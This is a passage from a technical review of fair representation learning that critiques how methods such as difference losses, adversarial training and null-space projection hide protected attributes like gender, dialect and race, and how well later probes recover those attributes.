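The objective does not look like a misprint. Sarhan's thesis repeats it, calls the method non-adversarial, and lists as an advantage that training does not alternate between competing objectives. The code could still differ from the formula, for example by holding the attribute classifier fixed during the entropy step, but neither the paper nor a co-author's page about it links to any code. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, includes the method among 11 algorithms it describes as re-implemented from "the original official codes", but does not discuss which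 parameters the entropy loss updates.

### How often the probe recovered the attribute

Sarhan and colleagues gave the probe the same architecture as the attribute classifier, a network with two hidden layers, and trained it on the frozen shared code. This is a stricter test than the entropy loss, because nothing in the probe's training pushes its predictions toward uncertainty.

The Adult dataset contains records of people's income, and the German dataset contains records of people's credit. YaleB contains photographs of 38 faces lit from five directions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of animals, vehicles and other things. The figures below are percentages from the supplement by Sarhan and colleagues.

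| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Majority guess | Baseline | Shared code | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender | 67.0 | 84.0 | 68.3 | 85.2 |
| German | Good or bad credit | Gender | 69.0 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 77.0 |
| YaleB | Which person | Light direction | 50.6 | 96.0 | 52.9 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Living or not | Which of 10 classes | 10.0 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 97.3 |
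| CIFAR-100 | Which of 20 groups | Which of 100 classes | 1.0 | 30.7 | 14.5 | 70.7 |

On Adult and German, the large drop from the baseline is partly a result of compression. The shared code has only two numbers on these datasets, compared with 100 on YaleB and 128 on the CIFAR datasets. A two-number code has little room for anything the task doesn't need, whatever losses the designer adds. The German baseline of 80% matches the figure Roy and Boddeti give for a classifier with access to the original records, which have 20 attributes each. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary income or credit classifier with a two-number code.

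The German result also has a large margin of error. Even if all 1,000 records were test data, the standard error would be 1.4 percentage points, so the two-point excess over the majority rate could easily be due to chance. Adult has 45,222 records. If a third of them were test data, the standard error would be about 0.4 points, and the 1.3-point excess would probably be real leakage.

Sarhan and colleagues also report only accuracy, which can be close to the majority rate even when a code contains information about the attribute. Suppose a code learned from the Adult dataset divides people into two equal groups, one 55% male and the other 79% male. Men are the majority in both groups, so the most accurate probe always predicts "male" and scores 67%, the same as it would without the code. Ranking people by their group's share of men would give an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.5 without the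 code.

Some of the older methods in their comparison score below the majority rate on Adult. One is a plain variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input and is not trained to hide gender. A probe recovered gender from its codes 66% of the time, one point less than always guessing the majority gender. A competent probe should at least match that guess, so the low score probably reflects a poor probe rather than a lack of gender information in the codes.

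The 50.6% majority rate for YaleB may be far too high a baseline. The training set has 190 images, 38 people times five directions, so each direction should be equally common. The majority rate must then come mainly from the other 1,096 images. If the probe was trained on the 190 images alone and the code held no information about direction, training would not favor the direction that is common in the test set, and the probe would be right about 20% of the time on average. Compared with 20%, 52.9% would be substantial leakage.

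The ranking also depends on which floor is used. Roy and Boddeti's method scored 40% on YaleB, which is closer to 20% than the score of Sarhan and colleagues' method, but further from the majority rate of 50.6%. Sarhan and colleagues count distance from the majority rate in either direction against a method, so their own method ranks higher.

Model selection also favours low leakage. Sarhan and colleagues trained with different settings and kept the model with the best trade-off between task accuracy and attribute accuracy, which are also the two figures they report. They do not mention using separate data to choose the model. If 20 settings leaked equally and their scores differed only by independent errors of 1.4 points, the lowest score would typically be more than two points below the true rate. They do not report how many settings they tried or how much the results varied over repeated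 runs.

### The floor set by the task label

For the CIFAR datasets, the majority rates of 10% and 1% are the wrong comparison, because the attribute determines the task label. Every photograph of a dog shows a living thing, for example, so any code that supports the task allows the imputation described earlier.

CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles, all equally common. Someone who knows only whether an image shows a living thing can pick one of the six or four classes at random and will be right

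$$0.6 \times \frac{1}{6} + 0.4 \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.20$$

of the time. In CIFAR-100, each of the 20 groups contains five classes, so a person who knows the group is right one time in five, again 20%. Roy and Boddeti describe the ideal result as 100% task accuracy with 10% attribute accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 1% on CIFAR-100. No code can achieve either.

Because the task classifier makes mistakes, the floor drops to roughly one fifth of its accuracy. For the method of Sarhan and colleagues, the floor is about 19% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The next table gives the same calculation for the other methods in their comparison, using the settings with task accuracy closest to theirs.

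| Method | CIFAR-10 floor | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-100 floor | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.6% | 23.4% | 14.4% | 30.7% |
| Standard adversary | 19.5% | 20.6% | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| Roy and Boddeti | 19.4% | 21.1% | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Sarhan and colleagues | 19.5% | 19.1% | 14.1% | 14.5% |

The method looks better against this floor than against the majority rate. On both datasets, the probe did about as well as the predicted task label alone would allow, and the differences of 0.4 and 0.3 points are within the sampling error for 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 is a weak test because even ordinary training leaked only about four points more than the floor. CIFAR-100 is a stronger test because ordinary training leaked 16 points more than the floor, but the standard adversary did almost as well there as the new method.

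A score at the floor can mean that the code contains nothing more about the attribute, or that the probe failed to detect what was there. Roy and Boddeti's results show that probes of this kind can miss a lot. At one CIFAR-10 setting, task accuracy was 92.3% and the probe recovered the class 12.0% of the time. Predicting the task label and then guessing at random among the classes with that label would have scored about 18.5%. On CIFAR-100, the probe scored 2.8% at a setting with 59.1% task accuracy, where the same strategy would have scored 11.8%. Their CIFAR-10 probe had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, similar to the 256 and 128 that Sarhan and colleagues used.

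The CIFAR tasks also make the entropy loss conflict with the task. A uniform output over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30 nats (natural-log units). A code that fully supports the task contains enough information to tell whether the image shows a living thing. Given that information, the correct class probabilities have an average entropy of at most 1.63 nats. The entropy loss can therefore reach zero only if the attribute classifier fails to use information in the code, or if the code loses information the task needs.

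The goal of making the two codes independent is unattainable here for a similar reason. A private code that identifies a dog also reveals that the image shows a living thing, which is what the shared code is supposed to contain. Sarhan and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-10 codes and noticed that the private code contained some information about the task. These datasets are useful for testing whether a method can discard detail that a task does not need, but they are less informative about attributes such as gender, which do not determine the task label.

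### Which parts of the method mattered

Sarhan and colleagues compared the full method with an ordinary classifier and four reduced versions. The first reduced version had neither the entropy loss nor $L_{OD}$, the second had only the entropy loss, the third had only $L_{OD}$ with perpendicular means, and the fourth had both losses but gave the two priors the same mean. All used settings chosen for the full method, which may have put the reduced versions at a disadvantage.

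Using both losses lowered attribute accuracy compared with the ordinary classifier. Except on CIFAR-10, using either loss alone did not noticeably improve on the version with neither. Sarhan and colleagues suggest that orthogonality alone does not enforce independence, so another constraint, such as the entropy loss, is needed. This agrees with the theory but understates the problem, because their prior means do not even enforce zero covariance.

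On CIFAR-10, $L_{OD}$ with perpendicular means and no entropy loss hid the class better than the full method did, but lowered task accuracy by 0.26%. The perpendicular prior means cannot explain why it hid the class better. Without the entropy loss, each classifier processes only one of the codes, so the encoder and classifier can completely absorb a shift in that code's prior mean. Training with perpendicular means therefore has the same possible solutions, with the same loss, as training with both means at zero.

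Compression is a more likely explanation. Telling living from non-living things takes very little information, so an encoder under pressure to keep its code simple would tend to drop the rest. Two observations fit this explanation, though neither proves it. The weight on $L_{OD}$ grew during training on CIFAR-10, while the weight on the entropy loss stayed constant. On Adult, changing the weight of $L_{OD}$ affected attribute accuracy more than changing the weight of the entropy loss did.

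A comparison with the version that has the same mean for both priors could isolate the effect of perpendicular means while the entropy loss is active. Sarhan and colleagues include that version in their chart but do not discuss the comparison separately. Even if the perpendicular version did better, the reason could be that the attribute classifier distinguishes the codes more easily.

They also found that the version with neither loss leaked less than the ordinary classifier on three of the five datasets. They conclude that adding a classifier for the attribute is enough to hide some of it from the task classifier. This conflicts with their equations, in which the attribute loss does not adjust the common features, so the shared code in this version is trained on the task loss alone. If their program followed the equations, the difference must come from something else, such as random noise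 in the codes, the size of the code or chance.

The supplement also compares the full method with the same version on task accuracy for what Sarhan and colleagues call the biased group. On YaleB, the full method raised this accuracy from 49.3% to 58.7% and overall accuracy from 86.5% to 89.2%. The gap between the two shrank from 37.2 to 30.6 points. On Adult and German, it shrank by less than one point.

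### Later runs of the method

*Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (2022) reran the method ten times on Adult, German and YaleB as a baseline for a new one. Its probe was linear, and it reports averages with standard deviations:

| Dataset | Attribute accuracy, original | Attribute accuracy, rerun | Task accuracy, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 68.3% | 68.9% ± 0.2 | 84.4% ± 0.1 |
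| German | 71.0% | 53.6% ± 12.9 | 78.1% ± 1.3 |
| YaleB | 52.9% | 14.8% ± 17.9 | 85.1% ± 0.9 |

The rerun on Adult confirms the original result. The linear probe did about two points better than a constant guess, with little variation between runs, so even the simplest kind of attacker can recover a little information about gender from the shared code.

The other two results are better evidence about the probes than about the codes. On German, always guessing the majority would be right 69% of the time, far above the average probe. On YaleB, the average is below the 20% expected from random guessing, and the standard deviation is larger than the average. Probes that gave the same answer for every image would produce a pattern like this, because they would be right about half the time if they named the most common light direction and about 12% of the time on average if they named another.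 The rerun uses 50% as the ideal score for both Adult and German, although a constant guess does better on each. It did not include the CIFAR datasets, where the original probe results were strongest.

Sarhan's thesis describes further tests by the same group on medical data, including brain scans and personal details from a study of autism. Hiding age did not reduce the accuracy of autism predictions, but hiding sex lowered it below that of an ordinary model. Sarhan suggests that sex may be important for predicting the diagnosis, or that the method may be unable to separate sex from the diagnosis. On such data, hiding an attribute well enough to lower the probe's score could make predictions less accurate for patients whose diagnosis depends on that attribute.

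*MEDFAIR* is a larger independent test, with ten medical image datasets and three runs per experiment, but it measured how well the models diagnose each group and did not train probes to recover age, sex or race from the shared code. None of the methods it tested, including this one, was significantly better than ordinary training at reducing the gap between groups or improving the worst group's results.

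## Experiments that measured the fairness of predictions

In experiments that measured fairness, difference losses and related penalties usually made predictions more equal across groups. Where researchers also trained a probe on the representation, it could often still recover the protected attribute. This can happen because a classifier can ignore information that a probe would use. A fairer classifier is therefore weak evidence that the loss removed any information from the representation.

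### A difference loss between adversaries

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, used the difference loss without a private code. They trained a sentiment classifier for tweets against three adversaries that all predicted dialect from the same code, and applied the loss to the adversaries' hidden layers. They hoped each adversary would detect dialect in a different way, so that the encoder would have to hide more of the dialect information. They found that without such a loss, adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn much the same thing.

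If $H_{A_i}$ contains the hidden outputs of adversary $i$ for a batch of tweets, the loss is

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lambda_{\text{diff}} \sum_{i \ne j} \left\|H_{A_i}^\top H_{A_j}\right\|_F^2.$$

As printed, this loss does not subtract averages, so two adversaries can satisfy it while relying on the same clue, as in the earlier example of uncentred codes. Centring would prevent this, but then the three adversaries could not all predict dialect well, because the shares of the variance in dialect that three uncorrelated hidden layers explain linearly add up to at most 1, by the inequality given earlier. Han and colleagues did find that too large a weight on the loss made the adversaries underfit and the predictions less fair.

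The data were the dialect tweets described earlier, with the same 80/20 skew in training and a balanced test set. A fixed network, pretrained to predict emojis, turned each tweet into 2,304 numbers, and two trainable layers reduced these to a 300-number code. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten runs, in percentages, with the gap in percentage points. The probes are linear, and random guessing would be right half the time.

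| Method | Sentiment accuracy | True positive rate gap | Dialect from code | Dialect from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 70.1 ± 0.2 |
| Null-space projection | 68.5 ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.3 | 66.6 ± 0.9 | 66.2 ± 0.8 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 2.2 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3 ± 0.5 | 63.2 ± 3.6 |
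| Three with difference loss | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5 ± 0.5 | 61.1 ± 2.3 |

Adding the difference loss to three adversaries reduced the true positive rate gap by 3.6 points. That is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Results also varied less between runs. The corresponding gap for sad tweets fell from 31.8 to 24.7 points, which is still large. However, a linear probe still recovered dialect from the representation about as often as with one adversary, and only one point less often than after ordinary training.

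Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested provides "meaningful privacy", partly because the pretrained encoder stayed fixed. But they describe the leakage in their introduction as "close to the lower-bound", which does not fit the 84.5% for the code and fits the 61.1% for the output only loosely.

### How a classifier can ignore what a probe can use

Suppose a tweet's code has two coordinates. The first, $s$, measures how happy the wording is. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages +1 for happy tweets and −1 for sad ones. The second, $d$, is +1 for African-American English and −1 for Standard American English. In the skewed training data, 80% of the tweets in the first dialect are happy, compared with 20% in the second, so the best classifier uses the score

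$$2s + d\ln 4,$$

and predicts "happy" when it is positive. On balanced test data, this classifier recognises 95% of the happy tweets in African-American English but only 62% of those in Standard American English. The gap is 33 points and overall accuracy is 79%.

If the classifier gives $d$ a weight of zero, it recognises 84% of the happy tweets in both dialects, so the gap disappears and accuracy rises to 84%. The code has not changed, and a linear probe can still predict the dialect from $d$ every time. This resembles Han and colleagues' results, where adversarial training improved both accuracy and fairness but left dialect easy to recover.

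An adversary could cause this by making the encoder shrink $d$ instead of removing it. If $d$ became ±0.01, the classifier would need a weight of about 139 on it to make the same biased predictions, and might never learn one that large. A new probe that first rescaled each coordinate would not need such a large weight. Han and colleagues' results do not show whether this happened in their network.

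### Null-space projection and skewed data

In Han and colleagues' experiment, iterative null-space projection (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) had the opposite result from adversarial training. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from finished codes, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier. It reduced linear recovery of dialect to 66.6%, by far the lowest figure, but the true positive rate gap was still 25.1 points.

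The skew in the training data may explain why the predictions remained unfair. If a code has zero covariance with dialect on the training tweets, every linear score computed from it has the same average in both groups. In the training data, one group's tweets are mostly happy and the other's mostly sad, so $s$ averages 0.6 in the first group and −0.6 in the second. Exact linear erasure has to replace $s$ with $s - 0.6d$ to equalise these averages. On balanced test tweets, a classifier using the new score would recognise 66% of the happy tweets in African-American English and 95% of those in Standard American English, a gap of 29 points in the opposite direction from before. Han and colleagues report only the size of the gap for null-space projection, so this explanation remains untested.

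A version by Shen and colleagues offers some support for it. They fitted each of 300 linear classifiers to tweets with a single sentiment, which avoids forcing a mostly happy group and a mostly sad group to have the same average. Their fairness score rose from 61.2 with ordinary training to 85.6. On the same scale, Han and colleagues' results come to roughly 59 with ordinary training and 66 with null-space projection. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the change in fitting may not explain the whole improvement.

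Shen and colleagues also attacked the codes with a neural network. It recovered dialect 86.7% of the time after null-space projection and 87.9% after ordinary training, so the projection gave almost no protection against this attack. The type of attacker mattered much less for codes from ordinary training, from which a linear attacker recovered dialect 84.8% of the time.

### Fair predictions without removal

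Han and colleagues' method was one of eight that Shen and colleagues compared. The next table gives their fairness score, where higher is fairer, and the percentage of people whose group the neural attacker identified. The groups are defined by dialect for the tweets and by gender for the biographies.

| Method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: attacker | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: attacker |
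|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| Null-space projection | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversaries with difference loss | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| FairBatch | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| EOGLB | 90.1 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |

FairBatch changes how often each kind of example appears in training, and EOGLB changes how much each kind counts in the loss. Neither is designed to hide the protected attribute. On the tweets, both methods produced predictions about as fair as adversarial training did, while dialect remained about as easy to recover from the representation as after ordinary training. Fairer predictions may therefore not require changing what the representation contains.

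The adversaries reduced leakage in this comparison by about nine points on each dataset, although the result on tweets varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.0 over five runs. The difference loss probably contributed little to this reduction. Shen and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01, whereas Han and colleagues had settled on about 5,000 and reported that the loss has little effect at small weights. Unless the two programs scale the loss very differently, Shen and colleagues were in effect testing three adversaries without the difference loss.

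The near-zero correlations reported earlier between the two kinds of fairness also rest on less data than the number of simulated points suggests. Shen and colleagues fitted normal distributions to five runs of each method and drew 20,000 simulated points from each of five groups of methods. This gives the groups equal influence but adds no new observations. One of the groups was Gate, which always leaks the attribute. Without Gate, the correlation between low leakage and fairness is still weak, at about 0.25 across the averages for the other seven methods on the tweets.

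### A frozen private encoder for chest X-rays

In *On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used a design closer to the original, with a shared code, a private code and a penalty on their overlap. They trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They aimed to protect race, sex and age together, each divided into two categories.

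They first trained a private encoder to predict all three attributes, then froze it while training the shared encoder. This prevents two of the failures described earlier. The private code cannot become empty, and training cannot reduce the overlap by removing the attribute from the private code instead of the shared one.

They call their first penalty row orthogonality, because they store codes with one row per coordinate and one column per image. Let $c_i$ be the values of shared coordinate $i$ across the images, and $p_j$ the values of private coordinate $j$. With $k$ coordinates in each code, the penalty is

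$$L_{\text{row}} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[(c_i - \mu_c)(p_j - \mu_p)^\top\right]^2.$$

Deng and colleagues define $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ as averages over the coordinates, which gives one number per image. If they were each coordinate's average over the images, this penalty would be the centred difference loss, up to scale. Suppose every shared coordinate is +1 for men and −1 for women. Subtracting each image's average coordinate leaves only zeros, so the penalty as printed is zero even though sex can be predicted perfectly from the shared code. The definition may be a mistake, since they describe the result as a covariance loss, which requires averages over images.

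The second penalty is column orthogonality. A singular value decomposition finds the three directions that account for most of the private codes, over 95% of their total variance. If the columns of $S$ are these directions, the penalty is the share of each shared code's squared length that lies along them:

$$L_{\text{col}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left\|S^\top h_{c,i}\right\|^2}{\left\|h_{c,i}\right\|^2}.$$

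Using only three directions leaves the shared code 125 of its 128 dimensions for the diagnosis, however many attributes are protected. But the two encoders train separately, so the same direction can represent different things in the two codes. Deng and colleagues recognise this problem for direct dot products between the codes, but projection onto $S$ does not solve it, because the shared encoder could still record sex in one of the remaining 125 directions without increasing the penalty.

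### What the X-ray results measured

In the original CheXpert data, the share of X-rays showing fluid differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the sexes and 1.7 between the racial groups. Deng and colleagues therefore left out patients until the gap was about 12 points for each attribute, which reduced the dataset from 127,130 samples to 88,215. They measured fairness across the eight combinations of race, sex and age. Their joint disparity is the largest difference between any two combinations in either the true positive rate or the true negative rate. The table gives means and standard deviations over five training runs.

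| Method | AUC | Joint disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.863 ± 0.005 | 0.224 ± 0.013 |
| Sarhan and colleagues | 0.856 ± 0.007 | 0.177 ± 0.016 |
| Adversary | 0.854 ± 0.002 | 0.130 ± 0.018 |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.858 ± 0.001 | 0.107 ± 0.013 |

The method halved the disparity produced by ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy. It clearly outperformed the method of Sarhan and colleagues, which uses perpendicular prior means, but outperformed a standard adversary by a much smaller margin. For race alone, the adversary was slightly fairer, with a disparity of 0.027 compared with the method's 0.033.

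Removing the column penalty lowered joint fairness by 2.4 points, and removing the row penalty lowered it by 1.8. The column penalty was therefore at least as useful as the row penalty, even though the shared encoder can satisfy it without losing any information about the attributes. Some of the improvement may have come from restricting the code in a way that made the classifier less likely to use the attributes.

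Deng and colleagues did not report training a probe on the shared code. They inspected it with a t-SNE plot and maps of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis. Their results therefore support using the method to make diagnoses fairer, but do not show whether someone with the codes could identify a patient's race, sex or age.

They also argue that row orthogonality does not make the shared code less useful. But a penalty on correlation works against the task when the label and the attribute are correlated. If the groups are equal in size, a 12-point gap means a correlation of about 0.13 between the diagnosis and each attribute, so the conflict is small here.

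Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove a related limit for every method that makes a code independent of an attribute. If the test data have the same distribution as the training data, removing the attribute either has no effect or hurts performance. They assume that ordinary training keeps only information that helps predict the label. Any information about the attribute that remains in the code is therefore useful, and removing it makes predictions worse.

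Real networks may not meet that assumption, because they can keep information they don't need. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment encoder retained dialect even when trained on balanced tweets, where dialect alone does not predict sentiment. Removing such information could be harmless.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues are largely consistent with their theorem. They tested an adversarial method on 11 combinations of medical dataset and attribute, including CheXpert with race, sex and age. When training and test data matched, the method never clearly improved accuracy for either group. When they biased the training data and tested on unbiased data, it could help the disadvantaged group if the bias affected the images and the attribute was easy to read from them. It gave little benefit when the bias was a difference in disease rates, the kind that Deng and colleagues created. Jones and colleagues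 measured accuracy within each group, so their results do not contradict the smaller disparities that Deng and colleagues found. But they make it doubtful that the method would improve diagnoses for patients in either group.

### Information shared by the task and the attribute

When the task label and the protected attribute are correlated, some information helps predict both. If it goes into the shared code, it reveals the attribute, and if it goes into the private code, the task classifier cannot use it. *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a third code, called the mutual code.

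The third code can isolate information that helps predict the label but also reveals the attribute. For example, let $m$, $t$ and $p$ be independent traits, each +1 or −1, with $m$ equally likely to be either and $t$ and $p$ equal to +1 about 82% of the time. Let the task label be $y = mt$ and the attribute be $z = mp$, which gives them a correlation of 0.4. Three independent codes can hold $t$, $p$ and $m$. The code with $t$ reveals nothing about the attribute, but on its own it also reveals nothing about the label. Adding $m$ determines the label, but $m$ matches the attribute 82% of the time, so the designer still has to decide how much of $m$ to use.

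Park and colleagues used three codes, called shared, private and mutual. They trained classifiers to predict the label from the shared code and the attribute from the private code. They also trained adversaries to predict the attribute from the shared code and the label from the private code, so that each code would lose that information. Instead of using a difference loss, they penalized total correlation, which is zero only when all three codes are independent. A reconstruction loss keeps the remaining information in the mutual code. After this training, another layer re-encodes the mutual code while an adversary tries to predict the attribute from the result. The task classifier receives the sum of the re-encoded mutual code and the shared code.

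In one test, Park and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces. The task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, and the protected attribute was sex. The two have a correlation of −0.40 in this dataset. The table shows the results as Park and colleagues added each part of the method, using figures from an earlier version, *README* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2020).

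| Version | True positive rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with two codes | 17.7 | 62.7% |
| Label classifier added | 15.6 | 65.3% |
| Adversaries added | 3.4 | 64.1% |
| Mutual code added but not used in prediction | 1.8 | 60.3% |
| Mutual code used unchanged | 19.8 | 67.1% |
| Mutual code used after re-encoding | 1.3 | 64.1% |

The adversaries reduced the gap by 12.2 points, and the third code then reduced it by another 2.1 points without changing accuracy. Park and colleagues give each method's fairest result and do not report variation between runs, so the 2.1-point reduction could be partly luck.

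Park and colleagues also tested how much each code revealed. A classifier using only the shared code correctly identified sex 63.0% of the time and attractiveness 60.3% of the time. The larger sex group makes up 57% of CelebA (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026, *FairNVT*), so the shared code probably still contained some information about sex. Park and colleagues do not report the same test for the combined code that the final classifier uses.

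Another result in the earlier version shows that a smaller gap can leave both groups worse off. With wavy hair as the task, the true positive rate gap between men and women fell from 47.1 points for a plain autoencoder to 13.4. The new classifier recognised wavy hair in 17.2% of the women who had it, down from 52.7%, and in 3.8% of the men who had it, down from 5.5%. Jones and colleagues call this effect "levelling down" and discuss it in other fairness methods.

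The same conflict arises when a linear projection removes the attribute. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) notes that projecting out every direction related to the attribute can substantially reduce accuracy if some also predict the task label. Its remedy likewise distinguishes the directions that help predict the label from those that do not.

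### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods usually start from a large pretrained network and train only a small part of it. *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (Cho, Cho and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a calculation that gives zero covariance directly. The method joins the features from a frozen task encoder to those from an encoder trained on the attribute, then multiplies the result by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. All the resulting coordinates are uncorrelated, so the method needs no penalty and no penalty weight. Separate linear classifiers then predict the task label from one half and the attribute from the other. Cho and colleagues report better results than existing methods on four image datasets, and acknowledge that zero covariance does not guarantee independence.

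Whitening can even add the attribute to a code that did not contain it separately. Suppose the task feature is the label $y$ and the other feature is the attribute $b$, both +1 or −1, and they match 80% of the time. After whitening, the task feature becomes approximately

$$1.19y - 0.40b.$$

The sign of the whitened task feature still gives the label. Its absolute value is 0.79 when the label and attribute match and 1.58 when they differ, so a nonlinear probe can recover the attribute every time. Before whitening, someone with the task feature could only have guessed the attribute from the label, which would have been right 80% of the time. Real features are less tidy, but the example shows why whitened features may be unsafe to release even if linear predictions from them are fair.

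Cho and colleagues also offer a correction that gives rare combinations of label and attribute more weight in the covariance matrix. With full correction, the two features in this example would be uncorrelated, and whitening would leave the label unchanged. They recommend only a quarter of the full correction, because full correction can overfit to the few examples of rare combinations.

*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who may not see people's protected attributes. A compliance officer who can see them trains a low-rank adapter to predict the protected attribute and gives the developer only the adapter. The developer then trains a task adapter with a penalty meant to keep its weights orthogonal to those of the officer's adapter. In tests on two collections of face images, this method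 reduced bias more consistently than adversarial training did, while maintaining or improving task performance.

However, the printed penalty does not reward orthogonality. For task matrices $A$ and $B$ and the officer's matrices $A_s$ and $B_s$, it is

$$\left\|A^\top A_s - I\right\|_F^2 + \left\|B^\top B_s - I\right\|_F^2.$$

Another term in the objective encourages each matrix to have orthogonal columns of length 1. If the columns meet this condition, the penalty is zero when the task adapter is an exact copy of the officer's. The identity matrix may be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes a penalty on correlation. Even a corrected penalty would compare only weights, so both adapters could still encode the same fact, as with the separated adapters described earlier. Kamalaruban and colleagues' fairness measures all concern predictions, so they would not detect this.

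Tang and colleagues' method, FairNVT, trains one adapter for the task and one for the attribute, and combines three protections. The orthogonality loss is the sum of the squared cosine between each input's two codes and the HSIC between the shared code and the attribute labels. A fairness loss penalises differences between groups in the average predicted probability. The method also adds random noise to the private code before joining it to the shared code as input to the task classifier. Tang and colleagues report that, on two face datasets and one dataset of biographies, attackers recovered the attribute less often and predictions became fairer.

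The cosine term has the weakness described earlier for rotated codes. The HSIC term acts on the attribute directly and could reduce leakage without it. The noise also gives a guarantee that holds for any attacker. Tang and colleagues limit the private code to length $C$ and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $C\sigma$ to each coordinate. If two groups are equally common, it follows that nobody who sees one noisy private code can identify the group with accuracy above

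$$\Phi(1/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 84% for $\sigma = 1$ and 63% for $\sigma = 3$. The guarantee does not cover the shared code, which receives no noise. It also weakens if an attacker can obtain several codes for the same person, because the method draws new noise each time and averaging would cancel much of it.

In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods usually define success as the failure of a particular adversary or probe. Their method maps the code to random Fourier features, which are sinusoidal functions of the original coordinates and can represent nonlinear patterns. It then estimates which directions in this larger space distinguish the groups and projects them out. This can remove information that a linear projection of the original code would miss, but the removal is still defined for a chosen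 family of functions, and an attacker can use others.

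## Tests with attackers the training never faced

Attackers trained after an encoder was finished have repeatedly recovered attributes that the encoder's training seemed to have removed. Most of these tests examined adversarial training and linear erasure, which are closely related to the difference loss but not identical to it, so the results apply to it only in part.

### A new attacker after adversarial training

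Elazar and Goldberg trained a sentiment encoder against an adversary until the adversary could predict dialect only about half the time on held-out tweets. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its codes. The new classifier predicted dialect correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 64.5% for an encoder trained without an adversary. When the encoder was trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, instead of the tweet's sentiment, the new classifier predicted dialect correctly about 63% of the time. Adversarial training reduced the leakage, but the adversary's accuracy understated how much remained.

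They also strengthened the adversary by making it larger, giving it more weight in the loss, or using several adversaries. These changes lowered leakage in some tests, but none reliably reduced the new attacker's accuracy to chance. Han and colleagues later used a difference loss to make three adversaries differ from one another, but this did no better, and a linear probe still predicted dialect with 84.5% accuracy.

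A small example shows how an adversary can be at chance while the code reveals everything. Let the code be $vz$, where $z$ is +1 or −1 for the two dialects and the encoder controls $v$. The adversary multiplies the code by a weight $w$. For small values, its logistic loss is about $\ln 2 - vw/2$. If the adversary lowers this loss while the encoder raises it, in very small steps, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{v}{2}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{w}{2}.$$

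The pair $(v, w)$ moves around a circle. Whenever $w$ is zero, the adversary gives every tweet a probability of one half, but $v$ is then farthest from zero and the sign of the code identifies the dialect. Over a full cycle, the adversary is right half the time. A new attacker learns from a fixed code and needs only the current sign of $v$. Real networks are far more complicated, but their adversaries also train on a code that keeps changing.

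### Eight fair representation methods under automated attack

Cerrato and colleagues argue that many neural networks cannot remove information at all. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant and applies an activation function. If every layer is one-to-one, different inputs always get different codes. The code $h$ then contains as much information about the attribute as the input $x$:

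$$I(h; z) = I(x; z).$$

Their theorem covers deterministic networks with one-to-one activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh. As printed, it omits the necessary condition that the weight matrices also be one-to-one on the data. A layer that gives dialect a weight of exactly zero produces the same code for two inputs that differ only in dialect, so it removes the information. If the weight is one millionth, the information remains in principle. Gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so the theorem is a good reason to expect faint traces of dialect to remain, but it does not prove that removal is impossible.

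The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because they map all negative values to zero. It also does not cover networks that add random noise or round their codes to a few values. This excludes the digit encoders in the released domain separation code, which end in ReLU units, and the random codes of Sarhan and colleagues. The theorem also does not show how hard recovery would be. As Cerrato and colleagues note, a classifier may do worse on the code than on the original data even when both contain the same information.

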